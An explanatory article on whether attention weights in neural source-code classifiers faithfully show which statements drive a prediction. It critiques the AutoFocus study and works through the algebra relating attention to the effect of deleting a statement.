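# Attention scores as a guide to which statements matter in neural program classifiers

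## What does it mean to read attention as a guide to the code that matters?

A neural program classifier is a neural network that takes source code as input and outputs a label with a confidence score. The label might name the algorithm a program implements or mark a function as vulnerable to attack. Many of these networks compute attention weights, which are non-negative numbers that sum to 1 and set how much each piece of the code contributes to a weighted average inside the network. Researchers and tool builders often shade the code by these weights and treat the darkest statements as the reason for the label. Whether they are right depends on what the weights are and on what it means for a statement to matter.

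Here is a short Java method:

```
1   void sort(int[] a) {
2       int n = a.length;
3       for (int i = 0; i < n - 1; i++) {
4           for (int j = 0; j < n - 1 - i; j++) {
5               if (a[j] > a[j + 1]) {
6                   int t = a[j];
7                   a[j] = a[j + 1];
8                   a[j + 1] = t;
9               }
10          }
11      }
12  }
```

Suppose a classifier labels the method "bubble sort". Someone who knows the algorithm would probably attribute the label to lines 5 to 8, which compare two neighbouring elements and swap them if they are out of order. The classifier may have relied on something else, and a correct label doesn't show what it used. In *Convolutional Neural Networks over Tree Structures for Programming Language Processing*, Mou, Li and colleagues (2014) trained one of the first neural program classifiers to sort student programs by which of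 104 exercises they solved, with 94.0% accuracy. But a support vector machine, an older kind of classifier, still reached 83.9% using only how often each symbol occurred. It had no information about the order of the statements, so it can't have followed the logic of any of the algorithms.

### How code becomes input

A classifier can receive code as a sequence of tokens, which are the words, numbers and punctuation marks of the text. The sorting method has 100 tokens, counting every bracket. Alternatively, the classifier can receive a syntax tree, which a parser builds from the code. The tree's nodes are elements such as statements, expressions and names. For the C statement `int a=b+3;` the tree has a declaration at the top, an addition below it, and `b` and `3` below the addition. The programs that Mou and colleagues used averaged 36 lines and 190 tree nodes, or about five nodes per line.

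Readers want lines or statements highlighted, rather than tokens or nodes. A line is a unit of layout, while a statement is a unit of grammar and can contain other statements. The method above has twelve lines but only seven statements, and the outer `for` statement runs from line 3 to line 11 and contains five of the others. Deleting line 3 leaves code that doesn't parse, whereas deleting the outer `for` statement leaves a method that only stores the array's length. Anyone who wants a statement score, which is one number per statement or line, therefore has to build it from the weights of smaller pieces.

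### Attention pooling

Programs vary in size, but the last layer of a classifier needs a vector of fixed length. Something has to merge the vectors of all the code elements into one. Mou and colleagues took the largest value in each dimension. Attention pooling takes a weighted average instead. Let $h_1, \dots, h_n$ be the vectors for the $n$ elements of a program, and let $a$ be one further vector, which the network learns in training and then uses for every program. The weight of element $i$ is

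$$\text{weight}_i = \frac{\exp(h_i \cdot a)}{\sum_j \exp(h_j \cdot a)}$$

and the vector for the whole program is

$$y = \sum_i \text{weight}_i \, h_i.$$

The dot product $h_i \cdot a$ gives each element a raw score, the exponential makes it positive, and the division makes the weights sum to 1. Three elements with raw scores of 2, 1 and 0 get weights of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Because of the division, a weight is relative to the rest of the program, so the same element can get 0.67 in one method and 0.05 in another with no change in its own vector. Training adjusts $a$ and all the other parameters only to get the labels right, and does not reward weights for being good explanations.

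The best-known early use of this on code is *code2vec* (Alon, Zilberstein and colleagues, 2018), a network that predicts a method's name from its body. The elements it pools are paths through the syntax tree. Each path joins two leaves, and the network takes as input the two leaf values and the chain of nodes between them. For the statement `x = 7;`, the path starts at `x`, climbs to the assignment and comes down to `7`. The network turns the three parts into vectors, merges them into one vector per path, and pools these vectors into $y$ with the formulas above. It then compares $y$ with a learned vector for every name in its vocabulary.

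Alon and colleagues give the example of a method that loops over a field called `elements` and returns `true` if it finds a target. The network correctly named it `contains`. The four heaviest paths had weights of 0.23, 0.14, 0.09 and 0.07, and the heaviest ran from `elements` through the loop and the `if` to the returned `true`. That path does seem to capture the gist of the method. They concluded that one can inspect the weights "to understand the relative importance of each path-context in a prediction". But the four weights add up to only 0.53, so nearly half of the total weight is on paths that the picture omits. The heaviest path also crosses three statements, so its weight of 0.23 can't be assigned to any one of them.

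Alon and colleagues also trained a version that gave every path an equal weight. Its F1 score (a combined measure of precision and recall, here over the words in the predicted names) was 49.4, compared with 58.4 for the model with learned weights. The learned weights therefore improve prediction overall, but this doesn't show that the path with the most weight in a given method had the most influence on the predicted name. Another variant learned a separate set of weights for each dimension of the vectors. It scored slightly higher, at 59.3, but each path then had many weights instead of one, and Alon and colleagues kept the simpler design because it was easier to interpret.

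### Self-attention

Most newer classifiers are transformers, the architecture that Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, introduced for machine translation. Here attention does a different job. It updates the vector of every token with a weighted average over the other tokens, and does so many times over:

$$\text{Attention}(Q, K, V) = \text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^\top}{\sqrt{d}}\right)V$$

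$Q$, $K$ and $V$ (for queries, keys and values) are matrices with one row per token. The network computes them by multiplying the current token vectors by learned matrices. The product $QK^\top$ holds a raw score for every pair of tokens. Dividing by $\sqrt{d}$, where $d$ is the number of entries in a key vector, keeps the scores from growing too large. The softmax exponentiates and divides as before, this time within each row, so row $i$ of the result holds token $i$'s weights on all the tokens.

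A transformer runs several copies of this side by side, called heads, each with its own learned matrices, and stacks the result in layers. The encoder of Vaswani and colleagues had eight heads in each of six layers. For the 100 tokens of the sorting method, attention pooling would give 100 weights, while that encoder would give 48 tables of 100 by 100, or 480,000 weights. No single table represents all the attention paid to the code, so someone has to decide which heads and layers to read and how to combine them. After the first layer, the vector at the position of `t` already contains a mixture of other tokens, so a weight on that position is not a weight on `t` alone.

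### Three meanings of "this statement matters"

When a tool highlights line 5, a reader could take that in at least three ways.

High attention on line 5 could mean that the model used that line. The natural measure of this is the deletion effect, the change in the classifier's output when someone removes the statement from the input. A model may depend heavily on names. When Alon and colleagues hid the names and other leaf values from code2vec and left only the shapes of the paths, its F1 score dropped from 58.4 to 12.3. A declaration like `boolean swapped = false;`, common in bubble sorts, might matter a lot to such a model just because of the word `swapped`. A model could in principle also rely on quirks of its training data. Mou and colleagues trained a bubble sort detector on positive examples made by pasting pre-written bubble sort snippets into some 4,000 other programs. Their network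 must have learned something more general than the quirks of those snippets, since it was right on 89.1% of real student programs where guessing would give 50%, but that accuracy doesn't show which statements it relied on.

Or it could mean that line 5 defines the algorithm or, for a vulnerability detector, that it causes the bug. This is a fact about the program and would hold if no classifier existed, but it isn't always clear-cut. Haque, Ali and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable Vulnerability Detection in C/C++ Using Edge-Aware Graph Attention Networks*, give the example of a C function that declares a buffer of 100 characters and then copies its input into the buffer without checking the length. The faulty line could be the copy or the declaration, or the fault could be the missing check, which isn't on any line.

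The last possibility is that a programmer would look at line 5. Psychologists of programming use the word "beacon" for a piece of code that signals what a program does. Crosby, Scholtz and Wiedenbeck (2002), in *The Roles Beacons Play in Comprehension for Novice and Expert Programmers*, tracked the eye movements of 19 people reading a binary search. The experienced readers concentrated on the complex statements, while the novices hardly distinguished between kinds of statement. So the answer depends on which programmer we mean. Where a programmer looks may also differ from where the bug is. *Where to Look When Repairing Code?* (2023), which compares developers with two neural repair models over 98 recorded bug-fixing sessions, treats agreement with the developers and attention to the buggy line as separate questions. The developers looked at operators a great deal, but neither model gave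 them much weight.

These meanings are easily confused. In *Towards Generation of Visual Attention Map for Source Code*, Itoh, Kubo and colleagues (2019) spread code2vec's path weights over the tokens of a word-counting program and compared the result with the gaze of one novice programmer. They got an area under the curve of 0.85, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, and called this moderate consistency. But they assumed that the weights showed which code was important, which is still in doubt, and used them to assess the programmer's reading. The five tokens with the most weight included `if`, `while` and the string that ends the loop, which are sensible choices, but also `args`, a parameter that the program never uses.

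*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) adopts a distinction between the *faithfulness* of an explanation, which is how accurately it reflects the model's reasoning, and its *plausibility*, which is how convincing it is to people. Faithfulness corresponds to the first meaning above. Plausibility is closest to the third, though people also find a highlighted line convincing when it happens to be the buggy one.

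The difference between a faithful attention map and a plausible one is clearest when the classifier is wrong. Suppose it labels a selection sort "bubble sort". A faithful map would highlight whatever misled it, perhaps a loop bound or a variable name, and would look odd. A map that highlighted the swap would look right but might not show what the classifier used. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that neither human judgement of an explanation nor human-made labels can measure faithfulness, because both bring in what people think the model *should* have used. On their argument, if a detector's highest-scored lines often include the labelled vulnerable ones, it has good localisation accuracy, which is useful but doesn't show that the scores explain its predictions.

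### What the reading takes for granted

To get from "this statement has a high score" to "this statement led to the label", three things have to hold.

The weights have to differ between elements. If all 100 tokens of the sorting method get about 0.01, the ranking is mostly noise.

The differences in attention must also remain meaningful after token weights are combined into statement scores. Adding up the weights inside each statement favors longer statements. If every token has a weight of exactly 0.01, the outer `for` loop scores 0.83 and `int t = a[j];` scores 0.08, so the loop appears ten times as "important" only because it contains more tokens.

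Finally, the statement scores have to track effects on the output. A weight determines how much of an element's vector enters the average, but not which label that vector favours. Reading any heat map also involves assuming that the parts of the input contribute independently, which Jacovi and Goldberg call the linearity assumption, without endorsing it. This assumption often fails for code. The comparison on line 5 and the swap below it may point to bubble sort only in combination, in which case there is no right way to divide the credit between them.

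Bui, Yu and Jiang's *AutoFocus* (2019) is unusual in stating the first and last of these as hypotheses to test. Kadem and Zheng (2026), in *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention*, observe that early work on transformers seldom stated the assumption that heavily weighted tokens matter to the decision, even as attention pictures became ubiquitous. Sometimes the assumption is presented as a description of the design. Tanwar, Manikandan and colleagues (2021), in *Multi-context Attention Fusion Neural Network for Software Vulnerability Identification*, write that their encoder gives higher weights to the paths that "decisively affect the chances of the code being vulnerable", though training such an encoder doesn't guarantee that. Recent work on vulnerability detection tends to be more careful. Haque and colleagues combine the weights with gradients, which measure how sensitive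 the training loss is to each input. *Evaluating Line-level Localization Ability of Learning-based Code Vulnerability Detection Models* (2025) starts from raw attention scores but adds a second method because, it argues, attention alone often doesn't fully capture the model's behaviour.

### Why people read the weights anyway

People use attention weights as a guide mostly because the weights are readily available. The network computes them in the same forward pass that produces the label, so they come "almost for free", as *Follow-up Attention* (Paltenghi, Pandita and colleagues, 2022) puts it. Measuring deletion effects takes a fresh run of the classifier for every statement, which means seven more runs for the sorting method and many more for a long file. The weights also seem closer to the model's actual computation than an explanation from a separate tool. Paltenghi and colleagues expected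 them to carry meaningful information about a model's decisions because attention is central to the transformer, and Vaswani and colleagues suggested more interpretable models as a side benefit of their design. The weights are also positive and sum to 1, so they are easily mistaken for percentages of responsibility, and the name "attention" encourages people to read them as a measure of importance.

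Attention weights are part of the computation that produces the output, which gives them an advantage over an explanation generated afterwards. But they can still be a poor summary of the whole computation. Jacovi and Goldberg would hold built-in explanations to the same tests as any other, and they name attention as a case where researchers assumed interpretability before checking it.

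## How was the idea tested on program statements?

Bui and colleagues tested the assumption on one family of programs. Their method, AutoFocus, measures how much attention each statement receives and how much the classifier's confidence changes when the statement is deleted. If the two measures rise and fall together, a tool could shade code by attention and skip the deletions. Their conference paper is only four pages long, so some of the gaps below may be in the description rather than in the work.

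### From a trained network to shaded code

The first of AutoFocus's six steps is to train a classifier that ends in attention pooling. Bui and colleagues adapted the tree network of Mou and colleagues and a gated graph neural network, which adds edges to the syntax tree and updates each node's vector several times from its neighbours' vectors. They used attention instead of Mou and colleagues' max pooling because a maximum doesn't show which nodes contributed more to the label.

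They then run the trained network on a test program $p$ and record $c(p)$, its confidence in the program's correct class. In the same step they compute a score for each statement by adding up the attention weights of its tree nodes:

$$a(s) = \sum_{i \in s} \text{weight}_i$$

In the 2019 paper, the sum covers the "children" of the statement. In Bui (2020), *Novel Deep Learning Methods Combined with Static Analysis for Source Code Processing*, a doctoral thesis that describes the same study, it covers all descendants. The sum for the outer `for` statement in the previous section's bubble sort method therefore includes the weights of the inner loop, the comparison and the swap, as well as those of the statement's own header.

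In the third step they delete a statement, along with everything nested inside it, and run the network again. They cut the statement out of the tree rather than the text, so the result doesn't have to compile. Without `int n = a.length;` the loops refer to a variable that no longer exists, but the network still gives an output, though how much that output means for such odd code is a separate worry. The fourth step is to compute the effect of the deletion, where $p'_s$ is the program without statement $s$:

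$$\delta(s) = c(p'_s) - c(p)$$

Next comes the comparison. For each program they compute the Pearson correlation between the two sets of numbers,

$$r = \frac{\sum_s (a(s) - \bar{a})(\delta(s) - \bar{\delta})}{\sqrt{\sum_s (a(s) - \bar{a})^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_s (\delta(s) - \bar{\delta})^2}},$$

where the bars mark averages over the program's statements. The result is 1 if the points lie exactly on a rising line, 0 if there is no linear relation, and −1 if they lie on a falling line.

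In the last step, Bui and colleagues built a display for the editor Visual Studio Code. It shades code from white for a score of 0 to black for a score of 1, and a token inside several nested statements takes the score of the innermost one. One pane shows the attention scores and another shows the deletion effects. The researchers describe the two as similar but slightly different.

### What an average of 0.65 means for one program

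The data were 1,023 different Java programs from GitHub, each implementing one of ten sorting algorithms. About 70% were used for training, 10% for validation and 20% for testing. The graph network classified 85% of the 200 test programs correctly. Across the test programs, the correlation averaged 0.65, with a standard deviation of 0.26. Bui and colleagues called this correlation strong. The correlations come only from the test programs, although the abstract mentions an evaluation on more than 1,000 programs. The paper gives results only for the graph network, not the tree network.

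The average is fairly precise. With 200 programs its standard error is about 0.02, so the two numbers almost certainly go together in this setting. But someone looking at a single shaded program needs to know how well they go together in that program, and this varies widely. The square of a correlation is the share of the variation in one quantity that a straight line through the other accounts for. That share is 42% at the average correlation of 0.65, 15% at one standard deviation below the average (0.39), and 83% at one standard deviation above (0.91). The reader can't tell from the shading which of these cases applies. They could find out by running the deletions, but the attention scores were meant to make that unnecessary.

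Some of this spread may be noise. The bubble sort method has seven statements, and correlations from seven independent points would vary by roughly 0.24 around a true value of 0.65 by chance. Correlations for longer programs would vary less. Bui and colleagues don't give the lengths of their programs, so it's hard to say whether attention is a better guide to some programs than to others. Since a noisy ranking of seven statements is no more useful than a wrong one, the cause of the spread makes little difference to someone reading a single map.

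The network misclassified 15% of the test programs, about 30. AutoFocus always measures confidence in the *correct* class, even for these programs. If the network labels a selection sort "bubble sort", the deletion effects measure changes in its confidence in "selection sort", not in the label it gave. The correlation therefore doesn't test whether attention explains the network's mistakes, which are the outputs people would most like explained.

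### Size alone could produce the correlation

Large statements tend to have higher summed weights, as the previous section showed, and deleting them removes more of the program. Nesting makes this worse because an outer loop always scores at least as high as anything inside it (weights are never negative), and deleting the loop also deletes its contents. Attention and deletion effects could therefore correlate even if the weights were unrelated to what the code does.

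In the bubble sort method, statement scores can correlate strongly with falls in confidence even when the attention is useless. Suppose again that all 100 tokens get the same weight, so a statement's score depends only on its size. (AutoFocus adds up tree nodes rather than tokens, but the principle is the same.) Suppose also that the classifier recognises the algorithm from one piece of code, so its confidence falls by a fixed amount when that piece is deleted and otherwise doesn't change. If the piece is line 7, `a[j] = a[j + 1];`, deleting line 7 itself, the `if` around it, or either of the two loops around that lowers the confidence. These four statements include the three largest in the method. The correlation between the statement scores and the falls in confidence is then 0.73, which is higher than the average in the study.

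The table repeats the calculation for each piece of code the classifier might rely on. The right-hand column uses the same useless attention but separates the header of each loop and `if` from its body, so no statement contains another.

| Piece the classifier relies on | Correlation, nested statements | Correlation, headers separated |
|---|---|---|
| `int n = a.length;` | −0.36 | −0.50 |
| Header of the outer `for` | 0.70 | 0.44 |
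| Header of the inner `for` | 0.89 | 0.61 |
| Header of the `if` | 0.94 | 0.27 |
| `int t = a[j];` | 0.69 | −0.41 |
| `a[j] = a[j + 1];` | 0.73 | −0.07 |
| `a[j + 1] = t;` | 0.70 | −0.33 |
| Average | 0.61 | 0.00 |

The example doesn't show that size produced the published result, even though 0.61 is close to 0.65. It uses one short, heavily nested method, whereas real programs have longer stretches of flat code. A real classifier also probably relies on more than one statement, and the trained weights were presumably not all equal. Still, the example shows that a correlation of 0.65 is weak evidence for attention until someone works out what size alone would give.

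Bui and colleagues report no comparison with statement length or random scores. They could have correlated the deletion effects with the number of nodes in each statement, or shuffled the weights among the nodes of each program and added them up again. Shuffling keeps the statement sizes but destroys whatever the attention had learned. Neither check requires training a new network. The same gap affects their other hypothesis, that attention gives *discriminative* scores, because statements with different numbers of nodes get different sums even when every weight is identical.

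A partial remedy in Bui's thesis is to treat the headers of loops and `if` statements as separate statements, as in the right-hand column. But Bui proposes this for a later search procedure and repeats the 0.65 figure unchanged. Separating the headers also wouldn't completely remove the effect of size, because a long header still gets more weight than a short assignment.

The problem also affects the display. The innermost statement around a loop's header is the loop itself, so the header gets the whole loop's score. With uniform attention, AutoFocus would shade `for (int i = 0; i < n - 1; i++)` almost black, at 0.83, and the three lines of the swap almost white, at around 0.1. A reader would probably conclude that the loop bounds were the main clue to the algorithm.

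Summed attention also increases with length outside code. *LBR* (2026) examines language models that recommend items to users, and finds that an item with a longer description tends to collect more total attention. It corrects for this by adding an offset to the raw scores before the softmax, which lowers the weights of tokens from long items and raises those from short ones. Recent work on code still uses the plain sum. *Where's the Bug?* (2025) locates faults by adding up the attention weights of the tokens in each line, and *Evaluating Line-level Localization Ability of Learning-based Code Vulnerability Detection Models* also adds up token scores without dividing by the number of tokens. Neither has the nesting problem, because lines don't contain one another, but both methods still favor long lines.

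### The sign of the effect and the order of deletion

Suppose that deleting the `if` statement lowers the network's confidence from 0.9 to 0.3, while deleting a declaration leaves it unchanged. By the formula above, $\delta$ is −0.6 for the `if` statement and 0 for the declaration. The declaration therefore has the higher $\delta$, although Bui and colleagues write that a higher $\delta$ may indicate a more important statement. Taken literally, a positive correlation between attention and $\delta$ would mean that attention scores tend to be higher for statements whose removal lowers confidence the least, or even raises it.

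They surely didn't mean that. Most likely they subtracted in the opposite order in practice, or ignored the sign. Bui's thesis has the same formula and the same sentence, so it doesn't show which they did.

The two possibilities can rank the same line very differently. Suppose a bubble sort contains a leftover line that makes it look like an insertion sort, so that deleting the line *raises* the confidence in "bubble sort". This line counts as the least important in the program if AutoFocus measures the fall in confidence, but may count as one of the most important if it ignores the sign. An attention weight is never negative, so it can't show by itself whether a line raises or lowers the confidence. *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026), which deletes sentences from text passages and records the change in language models' answers, found attention "uninformative about signed attribution". The choice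 hardly matters where nearly every deletion lowers the confidence, but Bui and colleagues don't say how often that was the case.

They also describe the deletions in two ways. In the overview, each altered program lacks one statement and is otherwise intact. In the detailed description, they delete statements in "greedy post order", which means inner statements before the outer ones that contain them, and go back one statement only when a deletion leads to a wrong classification. Under this description, the deletions seem to accumulate. If so, the swap and the comparison would already be missing when the outer loop was deleted, unless the procedure had put them back. And because the formula compares each altered program with the untouched original, the effect measured for a statement deleted late would include the effects of earlier deletions. This would give outer loops another advantage,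 since they are deleted after their contents.

The simpler reading is more likely, because Bui and colleagues write in their list of limitations that the method deletes one statement at a time, and according to Bui's thesis the finished implementation deletes components one by one. But someone trying to reproduce the 0.65 figure would have to guess both the sign and the order.

### Limits that the study acknowledged

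Bui and colleagues called their evaluation preliminary. They had tried only algorithm classification, and wanted tests on other networks and on tasks such as bug prediction. They suggested adding other explanation methods, including gradient-based ones, and working with units other than statements. They also thought it might be better to delete several pieces of code at once, to find the smallest amount of code needed for a correct classification.

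Bui's thesis develops a version of that last idea. The aim is to find the smallest set of statements whose removal changes the label, using attention to decide which to delete first. In a made-up example, a greedy search deletes statements 9, 2 and 3 before the label changes, starting with statement 9 because it has the most attention. A broader search that follows two candidates at each step finds that removing 2 and 3 is enough. Statement 9 therefore isn't in the smallest set despite having the highest score, which can happen even when the overall correlation is good. Bui left implementing these searches to future work.

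Another limitation they raised was that no programmers took part. They thought an evaluation with real programmers would be more convincing. Bui's thesis sketches one in which people would mark the code that makes a program a bubble sort, and Bui would compare their marks with the highlighted statements. By Jacovi and Goldberg's argument, this would measure how plausible the highlighting is, not whether it is faithful. Other researchers have since compared models' attention with that of programmers, with mixed results. According to the summary in *Do Machines and Humans Focus on Similar Code?* (2024), one study found that a code model's attention resembled programmers' gaze while they answered questions about code, another found poor agreement in code summarisation, and a third found consistent disagreement in code generation.

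### Later tests

Nobody seems to have published a replication of the sorting study that controls for statement size. Han, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *A Comparison of Code Embeddings and Beyond*, had most of what one would need. They trained the same kind of graph network, also with attention pooling, to classify C programs by which of 104 exercises they were written for, and it reached 96% accuracy. But because some of the eight models they compared had no attention, they explained all of them with integrated gradients, an attribution method that measures the output's sensitivity to each token as the input changes from blank to the real one. They didn't check whether the attention weights agreed with these attributions.

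Others kept interpreting attention weights without a deletion test. Mehrotra, Agarwal and colleagues (2020), in *Modeling Functional Similarity in Source Code with Graph-Based Siamese Networks*, built a detector for pieces of code that do the same job. They plotted its attention for one Java program and five similar ones. Creating an object to read the input got less attention than the array and the counting loop, which they took as a sign that the model attends to "the actual application logic". That may be right, but a match with a programmer's idea of the logic doesn't show which statements the detector used.

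*Fail-Aware and Explainable Test Oracle Prediction* (2026) includes the comparison with random statements that AutoFocus lacks, for a classifier that predicts whether a test will pass or fail. In 300 cases where the prediction was "fail", removing the three highest-ranked statements lowered the classifier's confidence by 0.36 on average, while removing three random statements lowered it by 0.03. The prediction flipped in 52% of cases when the highest-ranked statements were removed and in 6% when random ones were. The ranking came from integrated gradients, so the result isn't evidence for attention scores. The random sets also matched the chosen ones in number of statements but not necessarily in length, so size could account for part of the gap.

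Comparisons of attention with a random choice can give widely different results. *ICE* (2026) measures how often explanations of language models on text beat a random choice of words. In six combinations of model and dataset, attention beat the random choice between 52% and 86% of the time when the test deleted words. In the combination with 86%, the figure fell to 43%, worse than chance, when the test replaced the words with other text.

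Rabin, Hellendoorn and Alipour (2021) came closest to a second test on code in *Understanding Neural Code Intelligence Models Through Program Simplification*. They removed tokens from a program until they could remove no more without changing the model's prediction. Then they took about the same number of tokens with the most attention and counted how many were among the tokens that remained. The overlap averaged 64% for code2vec, 73% for code2seq, a related network that also predicts method names, and 86% for a transformer that finds wrongly used variables.

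This comparison is between single tokens, so large statements can't inflate it. Rabin and colleagues don't give a chance level, but one can estimate it for the two networks that predict names. The reduction left a little under 40% of the tokens on average, so the same number of tokens chosen at random would include roughly 40% of those that remained. Attention did clearly better, which is some evidence that it carries information beyond statement size. But it missed about a third of the tokens that code2vec needed. Rabin and colleagues describe code2vec's attention in one place as only poorly correlated with the essential tokens and in another as sharing a large portion of them. The transformer's 86% is harder to interpret because the procedure wasn't allowed to delete any occurrence of a variable, so attention that favoured variable names would have scored well whatever the prediction depended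 on.

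## When does high attention imply a large effect on the decision?

For a simple enough classifier, the effect of deleting a statement can be derived from the weights by algebra, without an experiment. Suppose that one pooling layer merges the element vectors $h_i$ into $y$, as in code2vec. The classifier then gives each label a raw score $w \cdot y$, called the *logit*, where $w$ is a vector learned for that label. The logit has not yet been converted to a confidence. Suppose also that deleting a statement leaves the vectors of all the other elements unchanged. Real code models break most of these assumptions, but the simple case shows what attention scores don't capture even when the assumptions hold.

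### The deletion formula

Let $A$ be the total weight of the elements in statement $S$, and let $m$ be the weighted mean of their vectors:

$$A = \sum_{i \in S} \text{weight}_i, \qquad m = \frac{1}{A}\sum_{i \in S} \text{weight}_i \, h_i.$$

The statement contributes $A\,m$ to $y$. Without it, the remaining weights sum to only $1 - A$, so the softmax scales them all up by $1/(1-A)$. The proportions between them stay the same because their raw scores haven't changed. The new program vector is therefore

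$$y' = \frac{y - A\,m}{1 - A},$$

and subtracting the old logit from the new one gives

$$w \cdot y' - w \cdot y = \frac{A}{1-A}\,\bigl(w \cdot y - w \cdot m\bigr).$$

The number $w \cdot m$ is the statement's *evidence* for the label. It equals the logit the classifier would give to a program consisting of $S$ alone. The logit of the whole program, $w \cdot y$, is the average evidence of its statements, weighted by attention. So attention determines one factor of the deletion effect, and the other is the difference between the statement's evidence and this average. Deleting a statement with 60% of the attention has no effect on the logit if the statement's evidence is exactly average.

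Take a program with three statements, whose logit is 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 2.0 + 0.1 × (−1.0) = 0.8:

| Statement | Weight | Evidence | Logit after deletion | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.6 | 0.5 | 1.25 | +0.45 |
| Second | 0.3 | 2.0 | 0.29 | −0.51 |
| Third | 0.1 | −1.0 | 1.00 | +0.20 |

A heat map would shade the first statement darkest, but deleting that statement raises the logit. Its evidence is positive but below average, so it mostly dilutes the effect of the second statement, which contributes most to the decision with half as much attention. If there are only two labels, deleting the second statement lowers the confidence from 0.69 to 0.57.

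The correlation between the weights and the falls in the logit is −0.36 here. If the sign of the changes is ignored, it becomes 0.67, about the same as the average in the AutoFocus study. Three statements are too few to draw conclusions about that study, but the example shows that attention can look like a good or a bad guide depending on whether the changes keep their sign, which Bui and colleagues left unclear.

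The result also depends on how we remove the statement. If we replace it with a neutral placeholder that has the same weight and evidence of 0, instead of cutting it out, the three logits are 0.5, 0.2 and 0.9, and removing the first statement now *lowers* the logit. Both results are correct, but cutting measures the evidence in the rest of the program on its own, while using a placeholder measures what the statement itself added.

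Lopardo, Precioso and Garreau (2024), in *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability*, worked out the blanking case for a one-layer transformer with several heads. They analysed LIME, a method that blanks random sets of words and fits a linear model to the resulting outputs. For long texts without repeated words, the LIME score of a token is approximately

$$\tfrac{3}{2}\;\text{average over heads of}\;\; w \cdot \bigl(\alpha\, v - \alpha' v'\bigr),$$

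where $\alpha$ is the token's attention weight, $v$ is the vector that the head averages, and $\alpha'$ and $v'$ are the same quantities for the placeholder. If $w \cdot v$ is zero, the token's own attention drops out of the score, however high it is.

### When the two rankings agree

When $A$ is small, $A/(1-A)$ is close to $A$, so the deletion effect is approximately attention times the gap in evidence. Chraki, Marza and colleagues (2026) derived the same product in *CAR-MIL*, for classifiers that pool patches of a medical image. The derivative of the logit with respect to a patch's raw attention score is the patch's weight times the difference between its evidence and the average.

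Ranking statements by attention gives the same order as ranking them by the fall in the logit only for some patterns of evidence. The best case is when evidence rises with attention. The most attended statement then also has the most evidence, and deleting it causes the largest fall. The two rankings agree for every statement with above-average evidence, since attention and evidence increase together. They can still disagree for statements with below-average evidence. Deleting a statement with a weight of 0.3 and slightly below-average evidence may raise the logit more than deleting one with a weight of 0.05 and much lower evidence.

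Similar evidence across all the statements can't explain why the rankings would agree. If every statement had the same evidence, every gap would be zero and no deletion would change anything. If the evidence differs, at least one deletion must raise the logit, because the gaps, weighted by attention, always sum to zero. If only the size of the effect matters, not its sign, the rankings agree under a weaker condition, that differences in attention outweigh differences in the size of the gaps. In the example, the factor $A/(1-A)$ is 3.5 times as large for the first statement as for the second, but the gap is four times as large for the second, so deleting the second has a slightly larger effect.

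In attention pooling, an element's raw score is $h_i \cdot a$ and its evidence is $h_i \cdot w$. If $a$ and $w$ point in the same direction, evidence rises with attention and the two rankings of elements are identical. *High-Dimensional Analysis of Single-Layer Attention for Sparse-Token Classification* (2025) gives some reason to expect training to bring the two vectors closer to alignment. It analyses a one-layer classifier where only a few tokens carry the signal for the label. After one step of training, the output vector already points partly along the signal, and a later step can turn the attention query, which plays the role of $a$, the same way.

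This helps less when there are many labels. A network that classifies ten sorting algorithms has ten vectors $w$ but only one $a$, which can't align with all of them. For a given program, the attention weights are also the same whichever label is being explained. The weights that supposedly explain why the network chose "bubble sort" would therefore also have to explain why it didn't choose "selection sort", even though deleting a statement will usually affect the two logits differently.

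Chraki and colleagues tested how well attention weights identify evidence for and against a label. Each input was a set of images of handwritten digits, and the label depended on whether the set contained an 8, a 9, both or neither. Ordinary attention pooling classified the sets almost perfectly, and its weights scored 86.8 out of 100 (the area under a precision-recall curve) at identifying the images that supported the label. The average score was only 53.1 when the weights also had to identify the images that counted against the label, with low attention read as counter-evidence. A low weight is therefore a poor sign that an input counts against the label. Chraki and colleagues raised the average to 89.7 by training a second set of weights to push the prediction the other way.

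#### Agreement with gradients is a different matter

Many studies compare attention with gradients rather than deletions, since gradients are cheaper. For a single head, the gradient that Lopardo and colleagues derived is

$$\nabla_{t} = \alpha_t \left[\, W_v^\top w + \frac{1}{\sqrt{d}}\Bigl(w \cdot v_t - \sum_s \alpha_s\, w \cdot v_s\Bigr) W_k^\top q \right],$$

where $W_v$ and $W_k$ are the learned matrices for values and keys, and $q$ is the query of the token that the classifier reads. The first term in the brackets covers changes in what the token contributes at its present weight. The second covers changes in the weight itself, and it contains the same gap in evidence as the deletion formula.

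Attention multiplies the whole expression, so Lopardo and colleagues expect some correlation between attention and gradients in such a model, though they warn that the correlation may fail in deeper models. But the first term is the same for every token. If a token's evidence is exactly average, its gradient is proportional to its attention, yet by the deletion formula, removing the token changes nothing. A study can therefore find that attention agrees well with gradients in a model where attention is a poor guide to the effect of deleting a token.

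### Elements that contain their neighbours

In most code models, a statement's vector also contains information from other elements, although we have assumed so far that it represents only that statement. This mixing has happened by the last layer of a transformer, or of the graph network in the AutoFocus study.

Suppose the pooling layer gives 0.8 of its attention to the comparison in a bubble sort and 0.2 to the swap, but earlier layers have already mixed the two. The comparison's vector is 40% comparison and 60% swap, and the swap's vector is 10% comparison and 90% swap. The comparison then contributes 0.8 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.34 of the average, and the swap contributes the other 0.66. The attention map would show the comparison four times as dark as the swap, although the swap contributes about twice as much to the average.

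The deletion formula fails here too, because deleting the swap removes its weight of 0.2 but also changes the comparison's vector, which the formula does not account for. Two vectors that include information from the same neighbours also become similar, so which of them gets the attention has little effect on the output.

In *On Identifiability in Transformers*, Brunner, Liu and colleagues (2019) used gradients to estimate how much the original token at each position contributes to that position's vector in each layer of BERT, a 12-layer transformer that Google trained on English text. The median contribution was 30.6% after the first layer, 14.4% after the sixth and 10.7% after the last. In the last two layers, some other token was the largest contributor at 30% of positions. A simple linear map could still recover 93% of the original tokens from the last layer, and most of the contribution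 from other tokens came from nearby ones. In code, nearby tokens often belong to the same statement or an adjacent one, so attention scores that are wrong about which tokens matter may be less wrong about which regions matter.

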